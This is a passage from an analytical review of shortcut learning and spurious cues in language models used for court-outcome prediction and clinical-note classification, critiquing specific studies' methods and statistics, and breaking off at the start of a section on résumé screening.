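Legal judgment prediction means forecasting a court's decision from a text that describes the case. People could use such forecasts to decide whether to sue or settle, and a wrong one might persuade someone to drop a claim they would have won. A real forecast has to rely on documents that exist before the decision, such as claim forms, but researchers can rarely get them. Most studies instead use published judgments, which judges write after deciding the case, partly to justify the decision.

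A model may be able to infer the outcome from a judgment even when the ruling has been removed. The account of the facts may contain phrases like "the claimant failed to establish", and it may omit facts that did not affect the decision. Both are leakage, because someone deciding whether to sue does not yet have a judgment to give the model.

Other features, such as a defendant's race, are known in advance but have no legal bearing on the case. Unlike leaked information, which raises the test score but is missing from pending cases, these features are still present in pending cases, so a model that relies on them may stay accurate while treating people unequally.

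In *Knowledge is Power*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) divide a case description into the facts that determine the judgment and everything else, including demographic details and writing style. They argue that under the rule of law, only the facts in the first group may affect the judgment. For example, a court should convict Bob of robbing Alice of her car regardless of his age, race or gender. But the parts of the text that most influenced Legal-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal documents, were mainly punctuation marks and function words.

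Real judges may fall short of this ideal, and an irrelevant cue then helps to forecast their decisions. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, used machine learning on 18,937 French rulings about where a child should live to test whether outcomes depend on the individual judge. A parent would want a forecast to include any such dependence, but a tool that advises judges should not reproduce it, so the same cue can be legitimate for the first use and spurious for the second.

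### The same cases before and after judgment

Cases at the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states, can be used to measure how much the source of the text matters. In some cases, the court sends the government a summary of the complaint, often years before ruling, and publishes it online. In 2021, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, trained models to predict whether the court would find a violation. One set of models used these early summaries as input, and the other used the facts section of the final judgments in the same cases. The table gives the macro F1 of a linear model and of H-BERT, a version of BERT for long documents. All training cases were decided before the test year.

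| Test year | Linear, judgments | Linear, early summaries | H-BERT, judgments | H-BERT, early summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

From 2016 to 2019, the models did 11 to 28 points better on judgments than on early summaries. This advantage nearly disappeared in 2020, and Medvedeva and colleagues could not find out why. The choice of model also mattered much less for real forecasting. H-BERT beat the linear model by 5 to 13 points on judgments from the first four years, but the two were within 2 points on the early summaries.

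Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole difference. An early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the facts in a judgment also reflect the state's reply and the court's investigation. The judgments' facts sections were also slightly longer, but cutting them to the length of the summaries left the linear model's score about the same.

### The employment tribunal study

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, had no early documents to compare with, so they looked for leakage inside the judgments. Their data come from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One decision often settles several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, and the dataset treats each of the 33,158 claims separately. For each claim, the models saw a description a few words long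 and a summary of the facts that averaged about 80 words. Language models wrote both from the judgment, and the prompt for the summaries was designed to exclude the outcome.

A language model also labeled the 32,030 training claims as a win, a loss or "other", which includes interim orders such as a request for more evidence. A human expert with access to the full judgments labeled the remaining 1,128 claims, which formed the test set. Two law PhD students specializing in employment law then predicted the outcomes of the test claims from the same short texts as the models. They also marked any text that gave the outcome away. Between them, they marked 289 claims, or 25.6%, so the prompt had not kept all the outcomes out of the texts.

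The best models, including a linear classifier that counts three-word phrases, had a macro F1 of about 62 out of 100. DeepSeek, a general-purpose language model, scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. The students scored about 51.

This doesn't show that the classifiers understood employment law better than the students. The classifiers had learned from 32,030 labeled claims how often each kind of claim succeeds, and the students had no such training set. A "loss" in these data also includes claims that the claimant withdrew or settled, and a claim's legal merits are a poor guide to whether that will happen.

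The broad definition of a loss would matter a great deal to anyone who acted on a forecast. Yerty, an employment rights platform, analysed more than 2,700 struck-out or dismissed cases, according to Thomson Reuters. Only 6% were struck out for having no reasonable prospect of success, and most ended because the claimant stopped engaging with the process. A forecast of "loss" may therefore partly reflect how often people with similar claims give up, which is no reason not to bring a sound claim.

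Most of the trained classifiers scored substantially higher on the claims marked as leaky than on the clean ones. A classifier that counts single words was the exception, scoring about one point lower on the leaky claims. Watson and colleagues suggest that it could not pick up multi-word giveaways such as "was unfairly dismissed". This explanation fits the scores, but leaky claims may also differ from clean ones in other ways, such as their mix of outcomes.

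### Three interventions

To test the role of leakage more directly, Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek screen the 5,000 three-word phrases that the linear classifier used. It flagged 200 of them as revealing the outcome, either openly or by implication. Examples are "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The researchers then trained or tested classifiers with and without these phrases:

| Experiment | Phrases in training | Phrases in testing | Macro F1 |
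|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | All | All | 62.27 |
| Suspect phrases only | The 200 | The 200 | 56.07 |
| Masked at test time | All | All but the 200 | 60.85 |
| Retrained without them | All but the 200 | All but the 200 | 61.62 |

A model given only the 200 phrases performs nearly as well as the full model. If the test claims have the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset, always answering "loss" would score about 22, and the phrases alone would provide roughly 85% of the full model's gain over that baseline. But the phrase-only model, like a hypothesis-only baseline, is trained separately, so its score doesn't show how much the full model relies on the phrases.

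The second experiment tests the full model. Masking the phrases lowered its score by 1.42 points, so it used them to some extent but could usually reach the same answer without them. Retraining reduced the gap to 0.65 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 1,128 test claims.

A phrase can be both sufficient and replaceable because other phrases can carry the same information. Suppose that the summary of every lost claim contains both "claimant failed to" and "no evidence that", and that no other summary contains either. A classifier trained on the first phrase alone would recognise every loss. One trained on both could still recognise every loss after the first was masked, and one retrained with the first masked would learn the second.

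The retraining result is hard to interpret because a retrained classifier can still rely entirely on leakage, as it does in the same example. Watson and colleagues conclude that models can extract genuine legal signals once the shortcuts are gone. But in real summaries, masking "claimant failed to" may leave "failed to establish", and facts that a judge selected to support the decision may leak the outcome without any telltale phrase. Deleting individual words didn't remove the publishers' style in Verma's fake-news audit either. The retrained classifier's score on the 839 claims that neither student marked as leaky would be more informative.

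### How good is the list of phrases?

All three experiments depend on DeepSeek's list, and the check on that list was small. A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently judged 30 phrases, of which DeepSeek had labeled 20 as leakage and 10 as not leakage. The reviewers agreed with each other on 73% of the phrases. DeepSeek's labels matched the PhD candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%. Random guessing would match the professor's about half the time, so the professor's judgments give almost no support to the list.

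Watson and colleagues reply that their experiments need a list with many revealing phrases and can tolerate some mistakes in it. This is reasonable for the masking test, but mistakes can inflate the other two results. If the list includes phrases that don't reveal the outcome, the 56.07 is too high an estimate of how well a model can do from leakage alone, and if it misses some that do, the 61.62 is too high an estimate of how well a model can do without leakage.

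One sign of the first problem is that the flagged phrases pointing towards a win included "unauthorised deduction from", part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages. A claimant would know the type of claim before going to the tribunal, and the phrase may predict a win simply because such claims often succeed.

The score also looks too high to come from leakage alone. If outcomes are distributed the same way among leaky and clean claims, a classifier that got every leaky claim (25.6% of the total) right and called all the others losses would have a macro F1 of about 51. The classifier trained on the 200 phrases scored 56, so the phrases probably also carry information about claims that neither student had marked. Either the students missed some leaks or the list contains legitimate evidence, and both may be true. Training another classifier on 200 unflagged phrases of similar frequency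 would help show whether the flagged ones are unusually predictive.

### Removing cues from human-rights cases

An earlier study shows that the tribunal's small masking effect shouldn't be taken as typical. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined a widely used dataset of about 11,000 cases, each labeled as a violation or a non-violation. Of the 3,549 non-violations in the training set, 2,608 were inadmissible cases, which the court had turned away for reasons such as late filing.

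The court's documents have a different layout for inadmissible cases, and this left several cues in the facts section:

- The word "represented" appears in 68% of non-violations and 17% of violations, because nearly all inadmissible cases open with a standard sentence about the applicant and their lawyer. In other cases this information is in a separate section that the dataset leaves out.
- That separate section also shifts the paragraph numbers. The first number in the text averages 1.8 for non-violations and 6.1 for violations.
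- Non-violations average 35 sentences and violations 55, since the court needs fewer facts to turn a case away.

Adding "represented" to the facts of a violation could flip a trained model's prediction. When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases only, macro F1 fell from 81 to 51. Retraining without the numbers brought it back to 83. The model could therefore be trained to do as well without the numbers, as it could without the tribunal phrases, but removing the numbers only at test time lowered the score by about 30 points, compared with 1.4 for the phrases. Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format of cases without numbers, particularly as some very short inadmissible cases have none.

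Medvedeva and colleagues also counted some inadmissible cases as non-violations, so the same layout differences may have contributed to their high scores on judgments.

T.Y.S.S and colleagues then tried to remove three further cues: the respondent state (the country accused), the length of the facts, and a list of suspicious words. To compile the list, they trained small decision trees to find words that predicted the outcome, then asked an expert on the court which of those words were legally irrelevant. This takes far less of an expert's time than rewriting or annotating whole cases.

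Their method, adversarial training, adds a second classifier for each cue k, which tries to recover the cue from the main model's internal representation of the text. The main model is trained to minimise

L_outcome − Σ_k λ_k L_k

where L_outcome is its error in predicting the judgment, L_k is the second classifier's error in recovering cue k, and λ_k sets how strongly to suppress that cue. The minus sign rewards the main model for a representation from which the cue is hard to recover.

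Removing all three cues hardly changed the scores. Macro F1 fell from 82.7 to 81.5 on the original task and rose from 67.3 to 69.3 on the task of predicting which alleged violations the court would uphold. To see whether the model was now using better evidence, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced it with those that legal experts had marked as relevant. Across five comparisons, the overlap rose by 2.6 to 4.0 percentage points, and three of these gains were statistically significant. But the highest overlap was only 46%, compared with 37% for paragraphs chosen at random. The researchers suspect that the model had partly switched to other spurious cues that their method could not find.

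The study also shows how hard it is to decide which words are irrelevant. The expert judged "religious" irrelevant to one task because the word alone isn't part of the legal reasoning, which depends on concepts such as freedom and pluralism. Another lawyer might well consider it relevant, and T.Y.S.S and colleagues acknowledge that experts may disagree.

They treated the respondent state as spurious because a judge should not decide a case by which government is involved. Medvedeva and colleagues deliberately kept it, since some countries are notorious for violating particular rights. Each choice suits a different use. An applicant's lawyer would want a forecast to account for the country's record. If the court used the same model to decide which complaints to examine first, a strong complaint against a country with a good record might have to wait.

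### Forecasting from court filings

The surest way to avoid leakage is to use only documents from before the outcome. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, did this for 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states. At each new filing, their model used only the record up to that point to estimate the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. They excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They also compared each case only with cases resolved before it began, and tested the model on the most recent fifth of the cases.

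The model's forecasts were correct 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. A simpler model, based on features such as the type of court, the area of law and the kinds of parties, reached 58%. The content of the documents, the outcomes of similar cases and the histories of the judges and law firms together added only three percentage points. The full model was right 95–97% of the time when it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, but it did so for only about one filing in twenty.

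These scores are free of the most obvious leakage, but the model may still use legally irrelevant cues. Its strongest predictors were the plaintiffs' success rates in similar earlier cases, followed by features such as the types of parties. Many state-court cases are routine claims by companies against individuals without a lawyer, and Lera and colleagues note that some outcomes may be predictable because of who the parties are. If most people who face such claims never respond, the model could predict that someone with a good defence will lose. The forecasts would still be useful on average to an insurer that handles thousands of claims, but a person with a good defence could lose money by believing one.

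### Who uses such predictions

Lera and colleagues write that lawyers, insurers and companies that fund lawsuits routinely forecast outcomes, though mostly by informal judgment. PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' law firms in the United States now use AI to identify the cases most likely to produce a large jury award. Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements*, describes the same trend from the insurers' side. Neither trade-press account establishes how accurate the predictions are.

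Evidence that courts use outcome prediction is scarce. Fikfak (2021) reported that the president of the European Court of Human Rights had said the court was looking into algorithmic decision-making to help with new applications. Medvedeva and colleagues oppose using models like theirs to make court decisions.

Workers in Britain are asking general chatbots about their chances of winning a claim. The law firm Irwin Mitchell says in *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints* that chatbots often exaggerate how badly an employer has breached a worker's rights and how much a tribunal might award. According to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, the minutes of a March 2026 meeting record employment judges' shared view that AI is contributing to more complex claims and inflated demands for compensation. Law firms that advise employers have an interest in this account,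 but the judges' view gives it some independent support. Encouraging a weak claim now does more harm to everyone involved, because the backlog of individual claims rose by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*.

According to Irwin Mitchell, a chatbot tells people what they want to hear and relies on the employee's account, which may leave out relevant facts. The early summaries in human-rights cases have the same limitation, and models given them were better at recognising violations than non-violations. Masking revealing phrases in old judgments would not prepare a model for one-sided accounts, because the facts in those judgments already reflect both sides.

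## Classifying clinical notes

Doctors and nurses record much of what they know about a patient in free text. Software that turns this text into structured data has to determine, for example, whether the patient uses drugs or has diabetes. The note is supposed to contain the answer, unlike the texts in the court studies, which were supposed to leave it out. This makes it easier to say which features are irrelevant. The stakes are high because a wrong entry in a medical record can affect how later doctors treat the patient.

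### Inferring drug use from alcohol

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, gave language models the "social history" part of hospital notes, which covers matters such as work, housing and substance use. The models had to say whether drug use was current, past, or absent or unknown. Annotators had labeled what each note says. In the paper's made-up example, "Patient occasionally uses alcohol. Denies any illicit drug use", the correct labels are current alcohol use and no drug use. The main measure is the false-positive rate:

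FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

where FP is the number of notes wrongly labeled as showing drug use, and TN is the number correctly labeled as not showing it.

Llama 3.1 70B, given only an instruction, wrongly reported drug use in 66.21% of the notes that record alcohol use and 28.83% of those that do not. It made the same error in 61.11% of the notes that record smoking and 29.76% of those that do not. The percentages imply 145 notes with alcohol use and 222 without.

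Words about alcohol explain only part of the 37-point gap for alcohol, because the two sets of notes differ in other ways. The published rates imply that 59% of the notes with alcohol use also record smoking, compared with 34% of the others. To isolate the effect of the words, Sakib and colleagues deleted the alcohol mentions and ran the model again. The rate in notes with alcohol use fell from 66.21% to 55.17%, so the words account for about 11 of the 37 points. Deletion also lowered the rate in the other notes, from 28.83% to 25.23%, presumably because many of them say the patient does not drink, so the gap shrank only from 37 to 30 points.

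The 11 points may be an underestimate. In this dataset, the annotated mention is often a single word such as "alcohol", and a separate annotation marks how often the patient drinks. Deleting only the mention from "occasionally uses alcohol" leaves "occasionally uses", which a reader could easily take to mean drugs. Replacing the whole sentence with "does not drink alcohol" would be a cleaner counterfactual edit. Deleting the alcohol and smoking mentions together might explain more of the gap, but the study reports only separate deletions.

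The other models show how poorly the raw gap measures reliance on the cue:

| Model | FPR, alcohol use recorded | FPR, not recorded | Fall in the first rate after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples in the prompt | 48.3% | 11.7% | 9.7 points |
| Med42 70B (medically tuned), three examples | 66.9% | 16.2% | 13.8 points |
| Qwen 72B, three examples | 62.8% | 46.9% | 11.0 points |
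| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 73.1% | 37.4% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on these notes | 32.4% | 12.2% | 5.5 points |

Qwen wrongly reported drug use in about half of all notes, so its gap was only 16 points for alcohol, and it had no gap for smoking. Deleting the alcohol words still lowered its false-positive rate about as much as Llama's. The reliance finding therefore holds for every model tested with deletion, though the size of the gap varies widely on the same notes.

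Med42, a version of Llama 3 tuned on medical material, had a higher false-positive rate than the general Llama 3.1 and lost more points after deletion. The tuning may not be the cause, since the two don't share exactly the same base model. Fine-tuning on notes of the same kind as the test notes cut the smaller Llama's false-positive rate by more than half in both sets of notes. But the training and test notes share documentation habits, so the improvement may not carry over to another hospital.

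The study also examines gender as a cue. Among notes with alcohol use, Llama 70B wrongly reported drug use for 71.15% of men and 53.66% of women. After fine-tuning, the smaller Llama's rates were 36.54% and 21.95%. Sakib and colleagues conclude that models use gender as an inappropriate signal, but the evidence is weak. The rates imply only 41 women and 104 men, so the first difference is on the edge of what chance could produce, and the second is within that range. Qwen made the error more often for women (68.29%) than for men (60.58%), and Llama 70B showed almost no gender difference in notes without alcohol use. The study also didn't test the same notes with the gender swapped, so the men's notes may have described heavier drinking.

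### Evidence about a population, but not about a note

People who drink heavily or smoke are more likely than others to use drugs. Whether alcohol use is a spurious cue depends on which question the model has to answer.

Suppose 15% of a hospital's drinkers use drugs, compared with 5% of its other patients. When a note doesn't mention drugs, a public-health office estimating total drug use could reasonably count drinking as evidence, and so could a nurse deciding which patients to ask. But a program that has to report a note's contents should ignore drinking, particularly if the note records that the patient denies using drugs. The same issue arose with the respondent state in human-rights cases.

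Population statistics wouldn't justify Llama's answers even for notes that don't mention drug use. In this example, a drinker has a 15% chance of using drugs, so "no known drug use" is still the best single answer. The study combines notes that deny drug use with notes that leave it unknown. Reporting a separate error rate for each group would show how often the model contradicted the text and how often it added information the text didn't contain.

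The errors could also distort research. If nobody in a population used drugs, Llama would still label about 66% of drinkers and 29% of other patients as drug users. A researcher who used these labels to study the link between drinking and drug use would find a strong association that the model had created.

Sakib and colleagues report only false positives because a false record of drug use can stigmatise a patient and bias later care. Missing actual drug use can also do harm, for example if a doctor prescribes a drug that interacts dangerously with one the patient is taking. A model that never reported drug use would have a false-positive rate of zero, so comparing remedies by that rate alone can be misleading.

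### A gender word and sixteen diseases

In a later study, *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) used a counterfactual edit to test the effect of gender. Llama 3.1 8B read hospital discharge summaries and judged whether each patient had a given disease. It judged each summary twice, once with the patient described as male and once as female. The test covered 16 diseases, with 243 to 598 summaries for each.

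The paper's abstract describes swapping a gender word "in clinical notes", but according to the methods section, the note stays the same, and the published prompt adds the sentence "The patient is a [gender]" after it. Discharge summaries usually contain words such as "he" or "she", so one of the two prompts will often contradict the note. The experiment therefore measures how the model responds to an added and possibly false statement, not how it would treat a man and a woman whose notes were consistent and otherwise identical.

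The flip rate ranged from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension, with an average of 25.1%. Because the correct answer is the same both times, at least one answer in every flipped pair must be wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates under the two prompts, the flip rate f therefore satisfies

f ≤ e₁ + e₂

For hypertension, this means that the average error rate is at least 26.75%.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner regard gender as diagnostically irrelevant to all 16 diseases, but gout is more common in men and gallstones are more common in women. These two diseases had the lowest flip rates, at 9.7% and 11.3%. If the model were using gender to judge how common a disease is, their flip rates would probably be among the highest. The gendered word may instead change the prediction when the model's confidence is already low.

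The study does not report a control for how often the answer changes when someone adds an equally irrelevant statement, such as the day of the week. Some of the flip rate could reflect general sensitivity to wording. When the researchers paraphrased the whole prompt, the average flip rate was 21.2%, so the problem isn't limited to one phrasing.

### Correcting answers inside the model

The study's remedy, Trajectory-Guided Steering, doesn't need to know what the cue is. Adversarial training, by contrast, requires someone to name each cue in advance. The new method relies on the fact that a language model processes text through a series of layers. A technique called the logit lens estimates what the model would answer if it stopped at a given layer. The margin at layer ℓ is

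m_ℓ = score(Yes) − score(No)

so a positive margin favors "Yes". The method compares the margin at an early layer, m_e, where the model first seems to commit to an answer, with the margin at the last layer, m_l. It then sets a correction c for that document:

- If both layers favor the same answer and the margin has grown by more than a threshold τ, the method supports that answer (c = m_e).
- If both favor "Yes" but the margin has not grown by more than τ, it opposes that answer (c = −m_e).
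- In all other cases, it leaves the answer alone (c = 0).

The margin used to produce the answer changes from m to

m′ = m + 2αc

where α sets the strength of the correction. The main experiment used α = 0.5 and τ = 0.5. If the early margin is 0.5 and the final margin is 0.4, for instance, the preference for "Yes" has not grown. The correction is −0.5, so the new margin is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the answer changes to "No".

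The method fixed 17.7% of the model's errors but made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. The model had far more correct answers than errors, so this means roughly 390 errors fixed and 190 introduced. Overall accuracy rose by a little over one percentage point, from about 87%. For 5 of the 16 diseases, the method introduced more errors than it fixed.

Its effect on gender flips was also uneven. The flip rate fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes, but it rose slightly for two diseases, and the average fell only from 25.1% to 21.5%. Still, the method seems to act on the right errors. It fixed 19.8% of the errors that occurred under only one gender word, compared with 4.9% of those that occurred under both. To check whether the first kind was simply easier to fix, the researchers pushed every error towards the correct answer with equal force, which fixed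 13.7% of the first kind and 14.8% of the second.

Some of the gain may be unrelated to gender. The prompt also allowed the answer "Questionable", which is never correct in the scored data. The researchers note that for many errors, the layers favored the right answer but the model gave a different one. This would happen if the model had answered "Questionable", and the correction would then have fixed the error by making the model give a definite answer.

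The researchers chose α and τ with a grid search on the same documents they used for the main results, which can make a method look better than it is. When they instead chose the values on 30% of the documents and tested on the rest, they got the same values and almost the same rates (17.7% fixed and 1.2% broken), so tuning on the same documents probably didn't inflate the main result.

The best settings depend on the data, however. On the drug-use notes from the earlier study, a strength of 0.5 broke slightly more answers than it fixed at every threshold tested. A strength of 1.0 fixed 78.9% of errors and broke 2.7% of correct answers. It also reduced how often deleting alcohol and smoking words changed the prediction, from 31.7% to 16.8%. A hospital would therefore need some labeled notes of its own to find a suitable strength, even though the method requires no training.

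### Step-by-step reasoning as a remedy

The two studies appear to conflict on a much simpler remedy, telling the model to reason step by step before answering. In the drug-use study, this was the most effective prompt tested on Llama 70B. The last column of the table gives the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a false positive in notes with and without recorded alcohol use.

| Prompt | FPR, alcohol use recorded | FPR, not recorded | Gap | Odds ratio |
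|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 points | 4.8 |
| Three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 points | 7.0 |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 points | 6.9 |
| Three examples and step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 points | 7.0 |
| Warning not to infer one habit from another | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 points | 12.0 |

The step-by-step prompt halved false positives in notes with alcohol use, but it also contained three examples, which alone lowered the rate from 66.2% to 48.3%. The instruction to reason therefore accounts for about 14 points of the 32-point drop. In the same comparison, it lowered Qwen's rate from 62.8% to 29.0% and Med42's from 66.9% to 48.3%.

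These results don't prove that the models relied less on alcohol. The warning lowered the false-positive rate by 25 points in notes with alcohol use and by 23 points in the others. It seems to have made Llama less likely to report drug use in general, much as a revised policy made ShieldGemma less likely to flag slurs of both kinds. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap between the two groups of notes shrank but the odds ratio rose, so the direction of the change depends on the measure. Without the number of missed drug users, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from classifying notes more accurately rather than reporting drug use less often.

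In the disease study, the step-by-step prompt fixed 35.7% of Llama 8B's errors but broke 47.5% of its correct answers, so accuracy fell from about 87% to roughly 50%. Two milder prompts, which told the model to be objective or to use only documented clinical findings, also lowered accuracy. The objectivity prompt fixed 20.5% of errors, more than Trajectory-Guided Steering did, but broke 3.6% of correct answers. Because the model gave six or seven correct answers for every error, a remedy has to fix errors at more than six times the rate it breaks correct answers to keep accuracy from falling.

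The different metrics explain part of the disagreement. The drug-use study counts only false positives, so a prompt that makes a model answer "yes" less often can only look better. The disease study also counts the true cases that such a prompt makes the model miss. The models' starting error rates also differed, and a model that misclassifies two-thirds of a set of notes has much more room to improve than one that is right 87% of the time.

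But metrics alone are unlikely to explain a break rate of 47.5%. Choosing between "Yes" and "No" at random would break 50% of correct answers, and reasoning about a note probably wouldn't make a model almost that bad at questions it had just answered correctly. Many of the outputs may have been unusable. The prompt required the final answer in a fixed format on a new line, and the researchers counted any output without a valid answer as wrong, although they excluded such outputs from the original predictions. Long reasoning often causes this kind of failure. In *MediQAl*, a French medical question set, some open models were still reasoning after 8,192 tokens and never finished their answers. The disease study doesn't report how many of the broken answers were unusable outputs.

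The models and prompts also differed. The drug-use study tested step-by-step reasoning on models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, gave them examples, and asked what a short note explicitly says. The disease study used a model with 8 billion parameters, gave no examples, and asked it to consider implicit evidence in a whole discharge summary. An instruction to weigh evidence for and against a diagnosis may have led the model to choose "Questionable" more often.

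So the two results, fewer false positives and lower accuracy, are compatible. Neither gives the flip rate with step-by-step reasoning, which would show whether this reasoning reduces reliance on a cue. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner had both datasets and could have run the same model with the same prompts on each. Reporting misses, unusable answers and flips separately would have done much to settle the question.

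More recent models probably suffer less from such prompts. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with health records, tested a remedy that changed only the prompt on seven large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The remedy changed each model's two average scores by −0.9 to +6.1 points. However, a model can reason soundly and still make the wrong decision. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a test on cancer care, found that conservative open-weight models mentioned the correct next step but decided otherwise in 7–9% of cases.

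### Rewording the patient's message

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that shouldn't affect the medical advice, including adding typos or extra spaces, using anxious or colorful language, and changing the patient's gender. Four models then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or receive a test or other medical resource.

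Unlike the gender study, this one controlled for random variation by asking each model about the original message more than once and subtracting the changes that occurred without rewording. After this subtraction, rewording changed the advice on managing at home in about 7% of cases on average. Colorful language had the largest effect (12.9 points), but even extra spaces changed the advice in 6.4% of cases. Wrong advice to stay at home, the more dangerous error, became about four points more common. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it alone would not have shown this increase.

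An extra space is unlikely to be correlated with any particular medical advice, so its effect is better described as brittleness (sensitivity to any change in the input) than as shortcut learning. Gourabathina and colleagues mainly interpret their results this way. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because balancing a cue across labels can't help if there is no correlation to remove. Gender, however, may be correlated with the advice. When extra spaces were added, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men, so even an apparently neutral change can affect one group more than another.

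A small language model did some of the rewriting in that study and may have changed the medical content. A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), checked for this by keeping only cases in which the majority of three physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewording. On these cases, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points of accuracy on average. Qwen 2.5 32B lost 16.3 points when judging whether a patient needed a visit, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 19.5 when judging whether a patient needed a test or referral. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but selecting cases this way largely guaranteed a small change, so the contrast with the models is less striking than it looks.

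The 2025 paper emphasised patients who wrongly received less care, while the follow-up found that rewording often made models recommend more unnecessary care. These findings are compatible because the 2025 measure of reduced care did not count changes towards more care. A hospital worried about crowded clinics and one worried about missed emergencies would therefore draw different conclusions from the same kind of test.

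Medical tuning does not reliably predict robustness here either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added demographic descriptions to medical questions without changing the clinical facts, and 1,097 of 5,400 answers changed (20.3%). OpenBioLLM was the least stable model, changing more than 60% of its answers for several descriptions. MedGemma, also a medical model, had the lowest rate of change. It was also relatively stable in the physician-checked study but had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, which shows that a model can be stable because it keeps giving wrong answers.

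### Altered exam questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions from a medical exam benchmark with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The six models were told to reason step by step, and all did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 to 57 correct answers, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29.

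The researchers argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, so a drop in accuracy suggests reliance on familiar answer patterns. This doesn't quite follow, because the altered question is harder. Choosing "None of the other answers" requires confidence that every other option is wrong, whereas the original answer only has to seem more plausible than the others. Some of the drop could come from this difference, or from a general tendency to avoid such an option. The test is therefore weaker evidence of shortcut learning than an edit that leaves the correct answer in place.

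The two models built for reasoning lost the least, but DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller reasoning model from the same family, was among the least stable when patients' messages changed. Robustness to one alteration didn't predict robustness to another, so the smaller losses don't clearly support reasoning as a remedy.

### Frontier models

Most of these results come from models that are now one or more generations old. The clearest test of the newest models is *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), which found that the style in which patients describe their symptoms, such as formal or colloquial, did not change the models' diagnoses. The main analysis covered five models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and the whole study made 115,200 model calls. It was an equivalence study, which tests whether any difference is too small to matter, so it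 provides stronger evidence than a study that simply fails to find a difference.

This result is good news for diagnosis, and it suggests that the older figures for colorful language shouldn't be applied to current models. But the older studies measured advice on whether to seek care, which may be more sensitive to tone than a diagnosis is. An anxious patient and a calm one could receive the same diagnosis but different advice about how soon to see a doctor. The result also doesn't show how models respond to gender, alcohol use or other cues that may be correlated with a diagnosis in medical records.

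Current systems can be very accurate, even when diagnosing difficult cases. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the MAI-DxO system worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It was right on 83% of very difficult published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult references. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Diagnosing a case this way is much harder than extracting a fact from a note.

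High accuracy still doesn't measure reliance on cues. Under the inequality from the gender experiment, a system with an error rate of 17% both before and after an irrelevant edit could change its answers in anywhere from 0% to 34% of cases. Published cases may also contain helpful cues, because their authors know the diagnosis when they decide which details to include, just as a judge knows the outcome when summarising the facts. MAI-DxO gets less of this help because it has to ask for information step by step, but the authors still influence what there is to find.

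According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish patients' outcomes, and Microsoft plans a hospital study. Researchers could already use the simulation to test cue reliance directly. They would need to measure the flip rate after a counterfactual edit and compare it with the variation between repeated runs of an unchanged case.

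## Résumé screening

A résumé doesn't say whether its author deserves an interview, whereas a clinical note usually contains the answer a model has to find. If the employer rejects the applicant, nobody learns how that person would have done in the job. Language models now make or prepare many of these decisions. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites surveys in which 26% of US organisations used AI for human-resources tasks in 2024 and 43% did in 2025, most commonly for hiring.

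A model can score each résumé separately against the job description, and the employer then sorts the scores. It can also compare two résumés at a time and pick the better one. Retrieval systems convert the job description and the résumés into lists of numbers and rank applicants by how similar their numbers are to the job's. With any of these methods, a cue can keep someone from getting an interview only if it moves them below another applicant or a cut-off.

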